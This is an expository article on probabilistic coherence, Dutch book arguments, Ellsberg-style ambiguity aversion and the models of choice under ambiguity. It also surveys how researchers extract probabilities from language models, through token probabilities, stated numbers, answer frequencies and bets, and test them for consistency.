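# Coherent probabilities and ambiguity attitudes in language models

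## What it means to act on coherent probabilities

A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one function that obeys the axioms of probability theory, called a probability measure, agrees with all of them. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and a dry day a 50% chance is incoherent, whatever the weather turns out to be. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed the idea between the 1920s and the 1950s as a standard for human belief and choice. Researchers now apply it to the answers large language models give when asked how likely an event is or which of several risky options to take. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) argues that researchers can use the classical theorems about belief and choice to test such answers without knowing the correct ones.

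In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Whether language models have credences is disputed, but the tests don't depend on resolving this. They check only whether a model's answers fit together as a rational agent's credences would.

### The probability axioms

The standard axioms come from the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who published them in 1933. They concern a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true, and events, which are groups of those possibilities. In the elementary version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) sets out, a function P is a probability function if it meets three conditions:

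- P(A) is at least 0 for every event A.
- The event that includes every possibility has probability 1.
- If A and B cannot both happen, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Three rules follow largely from the last condition, additivity. An event and its complement exclude each other and together cover everything, so P(A) + P(not A) = 1. If A divides into several cases that exclude one another, their probabilities add up to P(A). If B can happen only when A happens, B cannot be more probable than A, because A consists of B and the rest of A, and the rest has a probability of at least zero.

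The conditional probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is P(A and B) divided by P(B), provided P(B) is above zero. From this definition and additivity follows the law of total probability:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose a traveller puts the chance of a storm at 0.4, and the chance of a delayed flight at 0.5 if there is a storm and 0.1 if there is none. To be coherent, the traveller must put the overall chance of a delay at 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.26. An answer of 0.35 would seem sensible by itself, but it is inconsistent with the other three probabilities.

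Beyond these relations, the axioms require only that certainties have the value 1 and impossibilities the value 0. They leave every other starting value open.

### From choices to probabilities

Economists have mostly distrusted people's reports of their own beliefs and preferred to infer probabilities from their choices. Savage gave the best-known account of how to do this in 1954. In his theory, people choose among acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, so "$100 if it rains, nothing otherwise" is an act. Savage stated conditions on a person's preferences among acts and proved that anyone whose preferences meet them behaves as if guided by a single probability measure.

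Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, list the six axioms that suffice when acts have finitely many outcomes. In plain words:

- The person can rank all acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcomes on some event, changing those shared outcomes does not change which act the person prefers (the sure-thing principle).
- Replacing an outcome with a better one, on any event that matters to the person, improves the act.
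- Which of two events a person would rather stake a prize on does not depend on what the prize is.
- The person prefers some outcome to some other.
- It is possible to divide the world into pieces so small that changing the outcome on any one piece never reverses a strict preference.

The axiom about prizes yields a ranking of events by likelihood. If someone would rather win $100 on rain than on snow, and would still choose rain if the prize were a car or a holiday, they consider rain more likely than snow. Comparing events with the small pieces turns the ranking into numbers. Ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences, and a person who does not care which sequence carries the prize treats each as having probability 1/1,024. If that person would rather bet on rain than on any 307 sequences, but would rather bet on any 308 sequences than on rain, their probability of rain is between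 307/1,024 and 308/1,024, or about 0.30.

Savage's theorem also gives a utility function U, which measures how much the person values each outcome. An act that yields x₁ on event E₁, x₂ on event E₂ and so on has the expected utility U(x₁)P(E₁) + U(x₂)P(E₂) + …. The person ranks acts by their expected utility and chooses the highest. This is called subjective expected utility, where "subjective" refers to the probabilities, which may differ between people.

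### Probabilistic sophistication

Savage's axioms imply both that a person has probabilities and that the person uses them to average the utilities of payoffs. People can break the averaging rule even when their probabilities are coherent. Suppose someone prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but also prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. If $0 has utility zero, the first preference implies that U(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × U(4,000). The second implies that 0.2 × U(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × U(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives the opposite of the first result. No utility function fits both preferences, and because every chance in the example is known, the conflict cannot come from the person's beliefs. The French economist Maurice Allais drew attention to choices of this kind in 1953.

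Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, separated the two claims by deriving subjective probabilities from choices without assuming expected utility. They dropped the sure-thing principle and strengthened the axiom about prizes. A person who satisfies their conditions is probabilistically sophisticated. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, describe the condition as a two-stage procedure. The person first uses one probability measure to translate an act into a lottery, which is a list of outcomes with their chances. The person then values the lottery by any rule, which need not be expected utility. If an act yields outcome xᵢ when event Eᵢ occurs, its value is V(x₁, P(E₁); …; xₙ, P(Eₙ)) for some measure P and some function V. Economists ordinarily also require V to respect dominance, so that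 a better chance of the same prize is always better.

The rule V does not restrict an agent's attitude to risk. A probabilistically sophisticated agent may avoid risk or seek it, and may give certainty the special weight that Allais noticed. But it must value two bets equally if they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, whether the chance comes from a roulette wheel or a horse race, whether the odds are printed on the ticket or guessed, and however the ticket describes the event.

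Wakker (2013), in *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method*, doubts that the weaker condition can support Bayesian statistics. He argues that outside expected utility, an agent who updates by Bayes' rule lets outcomes that did not occur influence later decisions, and chains of decisions become intractable. This objection concerns sequences of choices. For single bets, the weaker condition is the fairer test because only agents who don't act on coherent probabilities fail it, while Savage's test may also fail agents who just have an unusual taste for risk.

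### Ellsberg's three-colour urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later became famous for leaking the Pentagon Papers, devised the standard counterexample. An urn holds 90 balls. Exactly 30 are red. The other 60 are yellow or black in a proportion that nobody discloses, so there may be no yellow balls or as many as 60. Someone will draw one ball, and a person chooses between bets in two pairs:

| | Red (30) | Yellow | Black |
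|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet on yellow | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on red or black | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet on yellow or black | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people strictly prefer red to yellow, and also strictly prefer yellow-or-black to red-or-black. Suppose a probability measure P lay behind these choices. The preference for red over yellow implies P(red) > P(yellow). The preference in the other pair implies P(yellow or black) > P(red or black). The colours exclude one another, so by additivity

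P(yellow) + P(black) > P(red) + P(black),

and subtracting P(black) from both sides leaves P(yellow) > P(red). The two preferences contradict each other. The argument makes no use of expected utility, and not even of the fact that a third of the balls are red. It uses only additivity and the assumption that people want a better chance of $100, so it refutes probabilistic sophistication as well as Savage's theory.

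Neither preference is odd by itself. A person who suspects that yellow balls are scarce might set P(yellow) at 0.2, and would then be right to bet on red over yellow. But that person must also set P(black) at about 0.47 and P(red or black) at 0.8, and so should choose red-or-black over yellow-or-black, which has a probability of two thirds.

The two favoured bets both have known odds. Red has exactly a one-third chance of winning, while yellow's chance could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. Yellow-or-black has exactly a two-thirds chance, while red-or-black's could be anywhere from one third to 1. Economists call uncertainty about the odds ambiguity, and they call a strict preference for known odds ambiguity aversion if no single probability measure can explain it. The reverse pattern, preferring yellow to red and red-or-black to yellow-or-black, also contradicts additivity.

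The word "strictly" matters because someone who thinks yellow exactly as likely as red is indifferent within both pairs, and may pick the known odds each time just to break the tie. Those choices are consistent with coherent probabilities. An experiment therefore has to show that people still prefer the known odds when the ambiguous bet carries a small bonus, or let them express indifference.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that meaningful probabilities cannot be inferred from such choices "even approximately or qualitatively". He also regarded the behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and economists have since built many models of it. Epstein and Zhang point out that most people would presumably give red a probability of one third and yellow-or-black two thirds, and would lack coherent probabilities only for events that include yellow or black but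 not both, because the mix of those 60 balls is unknown.

Human choices often depart from coherent probabilities. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets, each paying out in one of three states. Participants were told that one state had a probability of one third, but not the probabilities of the other two. The researchers scored each person's choices against several theories by how much the budgets would have to shrink for the choices to fit, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. For probabilistic sophistication with equal probabilities, 44.8% scored above 0.9 but nobody scored 1. The share above 0.9 was 28.6% for expected utility and 68.2% for a broad class of models that allow several probability measures at once. Some of the shortfall is unrelated to ambiguity, since only 20 of the 154 people made choices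 perfectly consistent with maximizing any utility function. Everyone would have failed a pass-or-fail test of probabilistic sophistication with equal probabilities, which is a good reason to measure the size of violations.

### Dutch books

De Finetti approached coherence through betting. He defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which that person would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets at the person's own prices that together lose that person money whatever happens.

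Suppose a person prices a $1 ticket on rain at 60 cents and a $1 ticket on no rain at 50 cents. A bettor sells the person both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. If the prices had added up to 90 cents, the bettor would have bought both tickets from the person and made the same sure profit.

The Dutch book theorem generalizes the example. If prices violate the probability axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* also gives the converse theorem, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. If the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Together, the theorems show that prices avoid a sure loss if and only if they are coherent. As Andrews stresses, a tester can check for a sure loss from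 the stated numbers alone, without knowing which events occurred, and can measure how incoherent the numbers are by the size of the largest sure loss.

The loss is hypothetical, and philosophers have questioned how much it proves. An incoherent agent can decline to bet, or may never meet a clever opponent. Alan Hájek has observed that the same faulty prices also guarantee the agent a gain if someone takes the opposite side of the bets. Ramsey's explanation suggests a better reading. He wrote that an agent who violates the axioms would choose differently depending on the form in which the options were offered, which he thought absurd. In the example, a ticket on rain and a ticket on no rain together always pay $1.00, but the person values them at $1.10 when they are priced separately and $1.00 when they are combined. The sure loss of $0.10 measures this inconsistency.

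The axioms require probability 1 for every logical truth, including those nobody has yet recognized. Someone who has no idea whether a difficult theorem is true may reasonably be 50% confident in it, but is still open to a Dutch book. Andrews's proposed tests avoid this problem by building the events from a known list of cases, so the logical relations among the events are clear from the start.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

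Coherence is about whether probabilities are consistent with one another. Calibration is about whether they match frequencies, so 30% of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance happen. Accuracy is about how close each forecast comes to the outcome. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

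Three hypothetical forecasters each state a probability for rain and another for a dry day on each of ten days, three of which turn out wet. Ann says 0.9 for rain and 0.1 for dry every day. Ben says 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry every day. Cora also says 0.3 for rain every day, but she says 1.0 for dry on four days that turn out dry and 0.5 on the other six, three of which are dry.

| | Coherent | Calibrated | Brier score |
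|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | no | 0.57 |
| Ben | yes | yes | 0.21 |
| Cora | no | yes | 0.18 |

Ann's forecasts are perfectly coherent but very poor. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, but anyone who checks the weather before betting will steadily win money from her. Cora's probabilities add up to 1.3 on four of the days and to 0.8 on the others, so a bettor could take money from her every day without knowing anything about the weather. Yet each probability she uses matches the frequency of the events she assigns it to, and she is more accurate than Ben because her forecasts of dry days contain information that his lack.

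Passing a test of coherence is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of belief requiring only coherence and proper updating on new evidence allows opinions "that we would normally call crazy". Failing the test does prove that at least one of the forecaster's probabilities differs from the true chance, if there is one, but it does not show which.

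### Stated numbers and choices between bets

A tester can ask for a probability or offer a bet, but the two methods measure different things. Wakker gives an example in which betting misleads. A person is indifferent between receiving $300,000 for certain and a bet that pays $1 million if event A happens. The same person is also indifferent between $300,000 for certain and a bet that pays $1 million if A does not happen. De Finetti's method would assign A and its complement probabilities of 0.3 each, which is incoherent because they sum to 0.6 instead of 1. But the person may well believe that A has a probability of 0.5 and dislike large risks. If $0 has zero utility and $300,000 has half the utility of $1 million, both preferences follow from that probability. De Finetti's method assumes that utility is proportional to the amount of money, which is reasonable only for small sums.

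Bets have other drawbacks as evidence of belief. A person may enjoy gambling or object to it. They may also ask more for a ticket than they would pay for it, so no single price can serve as the probability. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, observes that arguments from Dutch books, and from theorems like Savage's, depend on tying beliefs to preferences, and that preferences do not clearly belong to the theory of knowledge. Asking people to state their probabilities avoids inferring beliefs from preferences, but a person risks nothing by stating a number. Wakker calls introspection and verbal report a controversial empirical basis for a theory, since nothing obliges people to act on what they say.

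The two kinds of evidence can also disagree when neither is internally faulty. Andrews notes that a model could have coherent probabilities and rational preferences and still fail to integrate them. Ellsberg's urn illustrates this gap. A model asked for probabilities might give one third for each colour, which is coherent. The same model might strictly prefer a bet on red to one on yellow, and a bet on yellow-or-black to one on red-or-black. No probabilities can explain that pair of preferences. The violation would appear only in the model's choices, so a test of its stated probabilities would miss it.

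## How a probability is obtained from a language model

Testing a language model for coherence requires a readout, a procedure that turns the model's behaviour into a probability. Researchers mainly use four: they take the probability the model assigns to the first word of its answer, ask it to write a probability as a number, count how often it gives each answer over repeated runs, or infer a probability from the bets it accepts and the prices it sets.

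The choice of readout can change the result. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tests the coherence of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using two readouts. Each of 160 texts had exactly one of three labels. The researchers asked the model separately whether a given label applied and whether it did not. Coherent probabilities for those two questions sum to 1. The sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.293 with first-token probabilities and 0.122 with written probabilities. The first-token sums tended to fall below 1, while the written ones tended to exceed it. Both readouts show incoherence, but only the first-token readout shows Qwen leaning towards "no".

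### The first answer token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Li and colleagues gave Qwen a text, a question and an instruction to answer with one word, yes or no. They took the 100 most probable next tokens, ignored capitals and spaces, and added up the probabilities of all versions of "yes" and all versions of "no". The readout is then

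P = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)).

If "yes" has a total of 0.60, "no" has 0.30 and all other tokens share 0.10, the readout is 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67.

The division hides how much probability went to other words. Totals of 0.03 and 0.02 would give a readout of 0.60, even though the model would nearly always begin its reply with some other word. Li and colleagues therefore recorded the combined total before dividing. The median total was 0.968, and leaving out answers with a total below 0.8 hardly changed their main result.

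Longer answers create another problem because the same outcome can be worded in several ways. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads". A model divides its probability between the two based on how people usually phrase things, not on the coin. Lettered options give every outcome a single token, but a model may favour a letter or a position regardless of the text beside it. Li and colleagues therefore tested their options in all six possible orders.

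Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering, so their first token isn't the answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, *Beyond the Opening* (2026) found that the first token was mostly "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". A researcher can insert an empty thinking phase and read the token after it, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) did, but this measures the model without the reasoning its users rely on. Commercial services may also return only part of the distribution, which was the 20 most probable tokens for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

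### A number the model writes

For the written readout, Li and colleagues kept the text and the question but asked the model for the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no". They then divided each number by the sum of the two, so that the pair in each reply added up to 1. All the incoherence they found therefore came from comparing replies to different questions.

The method works on any model that can follow the instruction, including reasoning models and closed ones. Its main weakness is that models favor certain round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions, but was right on only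 79% of those. When they changed the scale to 60 to 100, the models' answers still clustered near the top.

Rounding alone can make a model's stated probabilities incoherent. If a model's behaviour otherwise fits a probability of one third for each of three outcomes, but it writes only multiples of 0.05, it will write 0.35 for each, and the three will sum to 1.05 instead of 1.

The written number also depends on the reasoning that precedes it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about a case several times, then collected several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A single reply is therefore a draw from a distribution, and two replies can conflict because the model reasoned differently each time.

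### The frequency of an answer

A researcher can also ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. If 70 of 100 replies are "yes", the resulting probability is 0.70, with a standard error of about 0.05. This method doesn't require access to token probabilities, and it works with long answers if the researcher first decides which wordings count as the same answer.

How often a model gives an answer across repeated samples depends on the sampling temperature T, which controls how random the output is. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. It will answer "yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 84% at 0.5 and about 99% at 0.2. If the model gives a one-word answer without reasoning, sampling at a temperature of 1 reproduces the first-token probability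 but takes more computation than reading it directly. If the model reasons before answering, the frequency averages over the different chains of thought.

Even at a temperature of 1, the frequency of a model's answers need not measure its belief. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely and must answer yes or no should answer "yes" every time. The frequency of "yes" would then be 100%, which shows only which answer the forecaster thinks is more likely.

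Asking a model to randomize in proportion to a probability doesn't solve this, because models do it badly. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will correctly write 0.7 when asked, but the token probabilities from which it samples its flips don't match that figure. *Failure to Mix* (2025) and *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describe similar failures. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), models asked to pick evenly among "left", "right", "up", "down" and "fire" favoured "up". With the words in a different order, they favoured "left" and "right".

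### Choices and prices

The last readout treats the model as a bettor. Suppose a bet wins r dollars if an event happens and loses one dollar if it does not. An agent that assigns the event probability p and maximizes expected money accepts the bet when p × r > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(r + 1). If it accepts at r = 4 and refuses at r = 2, its probability lies between 0.20 and 0.33. Offering more bets with r between 2 and 4 narrows the range. On the same assumption, de Finetti's ticket price gives the probability in one step.

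Inferring a probability from bets usually assumes that the agent is neutral about risking money. This assumption is the main source of distortion, since an agent that dislikes risk will refuse bets that its probability would justify. Smolin and Wilder gave models the same decision as a bet, as a probability threshold for acting, and as a pair of costs for the two possible errors. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the decision was a bet, even though the break-even point was the same. The strongest model they tested in this way, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this difference.

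The size of a model's bet can also indicate its confidence. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes a fictional betting market in which a model's bets of 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, and its very small bets were right much less often. Bet sizes like these rank the model's answers by confidence, but converting them into probabilities requires a further rule.

### How far the readouts agree

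Models other than Qwen also give different probabilities depending on how they are obtained. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared two ways of getting Llama-3.3-70B's distribution over travel destinations. The model gave nearly the same reply each time it was asked to name one destination, but listed about 35 when asked to write out a distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two results, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to a maximum of 1, was 0.64 at a temperature of 0.2 and still 0.61 at 1.0. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) found that, in simulated purchases, a model's stated choice probabilities differed from those implied by its token probabilities when it chose.

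The probability a model assigns to the same answer can depend on the prompt that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers that five open models had already given and measured the average probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The choice of prompt also changed how the answers ranked by token probability. Written confidence was better than token probability at ranking right answers above wrong ones after the bare question, but worse after the original prompt.

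Readouts can also differ in the information they carry. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate session, for a diagnosis. If the written probability contained everything the model had inferred about the patient, adding the diagnosis would not improve predictions of who was ill. This test requires no assumption about the model's utilities. The diagnosis did improve predictions in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset. On average, it reduced their squared error by 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout.

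Smolin and Wilder provide the best evidence on the other side. They collected 16 outputs per case, including written probabilities, decisions and bets, and fitted a statistical model in which all the outputs depend on one hidden number per case. For highly capable models, this number ranked held-out outputs correctly in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. In the best models, the written probability alone had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other outputs combined.

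These findings are compatible with incoherence, because predicting one of a model's outputs from another requires a stable relationship between them, not equal numbers. For example, a readout that always returns the square of a coherent probability ranks every case correctly and loses no information, but it turns 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.49 and 0.09, which sum to 0.58 instead of 1. A strong model's written probability can therefore be a good guide to its behaviour and still fail an additivity test.

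### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

People's choices between gambles can conflict with the prices they put on them, even when every probability is given. A gamble with a 90% chance of $10 and one with a 30% chance of $30 are both worth $9 on average. Many people choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, which economists call a preference reversal. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the finding to experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971.

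A preregistered experiment in May 2026 tested for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of this kind and eight control pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the experimenter asked each model in separate sessions which gamble it preferred, what it would sell the safer one for, and what it would sell the riskier one for. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, this came to 25,920 calls.

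Let p be the share of replies that choose the safer gamble, and q the probability that a randomly drawn price for the safer gamble exceeds one for the riskier, with ties counting half. The rate of inconsistency is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.35, the rate is 0.59. Random answers can inflate it, since a model that answered both tasks by tossing a coin would score 0.5. The experimenter therefore also reported the least disagreement that any pairing of the replies would leave, which is the difference between p and q, or 0.45 in the example. The results for the main prompt format, averaged over the four models, were:

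| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| All inconsistencies | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Least possible disagreement | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Reasoning reduced inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. But much of the improvement came from less random replies. The part of total inconsistency above the minimum fell by 10.6 percentage points, from 14.2 to 3.6, while the minimum fell by 7.1. Inconsistency was low on the control pairs, so the models could compare gambles when they did not have to trade probability against prize. The experiment balanced the order of the gambles, and only nine replies were unreadable.

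The cause is less clear. *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015) explains that people give more weight to the size of the prize when they set a price than when they make a choice. The same could be true of language models, or they may have learned the pattern from published accounts of the human experiments. Each question went to a separate session, so the experiment also doesn't show whether a model would give contradictory answers within one conversation.

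If an agent systematically prices one gamble higher but chooses the other, a single set of preferences can't explain both its prices and its choices. Suppose the agent ranks gambles and sums of money on one scale, and prices each gamble at the sum it values equally. If it prices the riskier gamble at $12 and the safer one at $9, it must value the riskier gamble more, because it prefers $12 to $9. But choosing the safer gamble implies that it values the safer one more. This argument doesn't rely on expected utility, and different beliefs about the odds can't explain the contradiction, because the odds are given in the question.

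The same conflict would distort any probability inferred from these answers. Under de Finetti's assumption that utility is proportional to money, a price of $12 for a chance to win $30 implies a probability of 0.40. Preferring a 90% chance of $10 to that bet implies a probability of at most 0.30. The prompt gives the chance as 30%, so the difference comes from the task rather than the model's estimate of the odds.

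### Separating beliefs from utilities

When the odds are unknown, even perfectly consistent choices each give only one equation with two unknowns, the probability and the person's utility for money. In Wakker's example of the $1 million bet, the same indifference fitted a probability of 0.3 or 0.5, depending on that utility.

In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) studied to what extent more data can resolve this. In Helzner's statistical model, an option r has expected utility ηᵣ = Σₖ ψᵣₖvₖ, where ψᵣₖ is the agent's probability that the option leads to outcome k and vₖ is the utility of that outcome. The agent chooses r with probability proportional to exp(αηᵣ). α measures how reliably the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, so 0 means random choice and very large values mean near-perfect maximization.

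Beliefs and utilities affect choices only through η. If a model often forwards an insurance claim for investigation, it may assign a high probability to fraud or a very low utility to missing a fraud, and many combinations of the two produce almost the same choices. Helzner simulated agents with known beliefs and utilities and tried to recover them from their choices. The estimates of α were good, but those of beliefs and utilities were imprecise, and their errors were correlated.

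The textbook way to separate beliefs from utilities is to add gambles with known odds. Beliefs don't affect choices between these gambles, so researchers can use the choices to infer utilities and then solve for beliefs. Helzner proved that a sufficiently varied set of such gambles identifies the utilities in principle. But in 100 simulated datasets, replacing 25 of 50 ordinary choices with known-odds choices narrowed the uncertainty range for utilities by only about 0.8% and left the average error essentially unchanged. Helzner had not optimized the gambles for this purpose, so a better set might do more. Still, researchers can't assume that an experiment of ordinary size separates beliefs from utilities just because it includes some known odds.

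A researcher can avoid measuring utilities by keeping the prize constant. The model chooses between $100 if the event happens and $100 with a known chance, and the researcher varies that chance until the model switches. Because the prizes are identical, the switching point does not depend on the utility of money. It equals the model's probability for the event only if the model treats known and unknown odds alike. An ambiguity-averse model would accept a lower known chance, so its switching point would understate the probability it assigns to the event.

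### What a test must hold fixed

Before anyone can attribute an inconsistency to the model, the test has to exclude the measurement as its source. All the questions in a comparison need the same readout, model version, temperature and reasoning setting. Beyond that, the experiments point to several controls:

- Asking identical questions more than once shows how much answers vary by chance. When Li and colleagues repeated some of their first-token questions to Qwen, the answers moved by 0.005 on average, far too little to explain a violation of 0.293.
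- Rewording a question without changing its meaning shows how much of a violation is sensitivity to phrasing. Li and colleagues had no such control, and acknowledge that phrasing may account for part of what they measured.
- Rotating the options prevents a preference for a letter or position from passing as a belief.
- Asking for more decimal places limits the effect of rounding. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked for four, so that rounding to the requested precision could create a sure profit of at most 0.00005 per unit staked. This limit does not cover a model's own habit of writing round numbers.
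- Comparing cases with similar probabilities matters when the test ranks two models. Answers close to 0 or 1 leave little room for error, so a more confident model can look more coherent than it is.
- Keeping the prizes and the task the same across bets stops a difference in utilities, or between choosing and pricing, from looking like a difference in probabilities.

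## How ambiguity attitudes are modelled and measured

Many people prefer red to yellow in Ellsberg's urn and also prefer yellow-or-black to red-or-black. Economists have built several theories to describe these preferences. Each theory drops the assumption that a single probability measure explains every choice. Most replace that measure with either a set of measures or a score for each event that need not be additive. The theories also help show what an experiment must record before a preference for known odds counts as ambiguity aversion.

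### Models of choice under ambiguity

Marciano Siniscalchi's short survey *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* describes the standard models. In the formulas below, f is an act and E_P[U(f)] is its expected utility if P is the correct probability measure.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. The agent has a set C of probability measures and values each act by its worst case:

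V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[U(f)]

C is the set of probability measures the agent considers plausible. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested that a person with too little information to settle on one measure considers several, and that a cautious person evaluates each option using the measure least favourable to it. If C has only one member, the formula reduces to expected utility.

If $100 has a utility of 1 and $0 has a utility of 0, a bet is worth its lowest probability of winning. Suppose the agent accepts that P(red) is 1/3 and considers every value of P(yellow) from 1/4 to 5/12 plausible. Since yellow and black share the remaining 2/3, P(black) has the same range.

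| Bet | Probability of winning | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Yellow | 1/4 to 5/12 | 1/4 |
| Red or black | 7/12 to 3/4 | 7/12 |
| Yellow or black | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent makes both Ellsberg choices, because 1/3 exceeds 1/4 and 2/3 exceeds 7/12. It values a bet on yellow as if yellow balls were scarce, but a bet on red or black as if yellow balls were plentiful.

The alpha version of maxmin also gives some weight to the best case:

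V(f) = α × min E_P[U(f)] + (1 − α) × max E_P[U(f)]

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the worst case. In the example, yellow is worth 5/12 − α/6, which is less than 1/3 only if α is above 1/2. But choices may not reveal α. Dembo and colleagues point out that a wide set of measures with a moderate α can produce the same choices as a narrow set with a high α. For example, the agent in the table has α = 1 and a range of 1/4 to 5/12 for P(yellow). An agent with α = 5/8 and a range of 0 to 2/3 values every bet on this urn identically.

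Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility, also from 1989, keeps one number per event but drops additivity. The numbers form a capacity v, which gives the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1, and never gives an event less than it gives any part of that event. To value an act, rank its outcomes from the best, x₁ on event E₁, to the worst, xₙ on Eₙ. Each utility is then weighted by how much its event adds to the capacity of the events ranked above it:

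V(f) = Σᵢ U(xᵢ) × [v(E₁ or … or Eᵢ) − v(E₁ or … or Eᵢ₋₁)]

The capacity of an event measures how willing the agent is to bet on it. This example uses the maxmin values in the table as capacities and treats black like yellow. If a bet pays $100 on yellow, $50 on red and nothing on black, yellow has a weight of 1/4, red 7/12 − 1/4 = 1/3, and black the remaining 5/12. Swapping the prizes on yellow and black also swaps their weights. The weights depend on which colour pays least, so no single probability measure can reproduce them.

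Schmeidler defined ambiguity aversion as a preference for hedging, meaning that a person who considers two acts equally good likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. The agent in the example values bets on yellow and black at 1/4 each. If a fair coin decides which bet it holds, its chance of winning is 1/2 if the ball is yellow or black, so its overall chance is 1/3 whatever the mix of yellow and black balls. Schmeidler proved that a Choquet agent has this preference exactly when v(A or B) + v(A and B) is at least v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. Every such agent is also a maxmin agent.

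Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji's smooth model has the agent judge how likely each measure is to be the right one:

V(f) = ∫ φ(E_P[U(f)]) dμ(P)

Here μ is the agent's probability distribution over the measures, and the curvature of φ represents its attitude to ambiguity. A concave φ makes the agent ambiguity-averse, while a linear φ gives expected utility under the average measure. Suppose μ gives equal weight to P(yellow) = 1/4 and P(yellow) = 5/12, and φ is the square root. The agent then values a bet on yellow as much as a bet with a known 0.328 chance of winning, and a bet on red-or-black as much as one with a known 0.664 chance. It still makes both Ellsberg choices, but by a far smaller margin than the maxmin agent.

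Truman Bewley suggested instead that ambiguity leaves some acts unranked. In his model, an agent prefers one act to another only if every measure in C favours it. With the range above, the agent has no preference between red and yellow. If an experiment forces it to choose, a habit of picking known odds could look like a preference.

### Lower probabilities and betting prices

An event's lower probability is the smallest probability that any measure in C gives it. In the example, the lower probability is 1/4 for yellow and 7/12 for not-yellow. These add up to 5/6, although one of the two events must happen.

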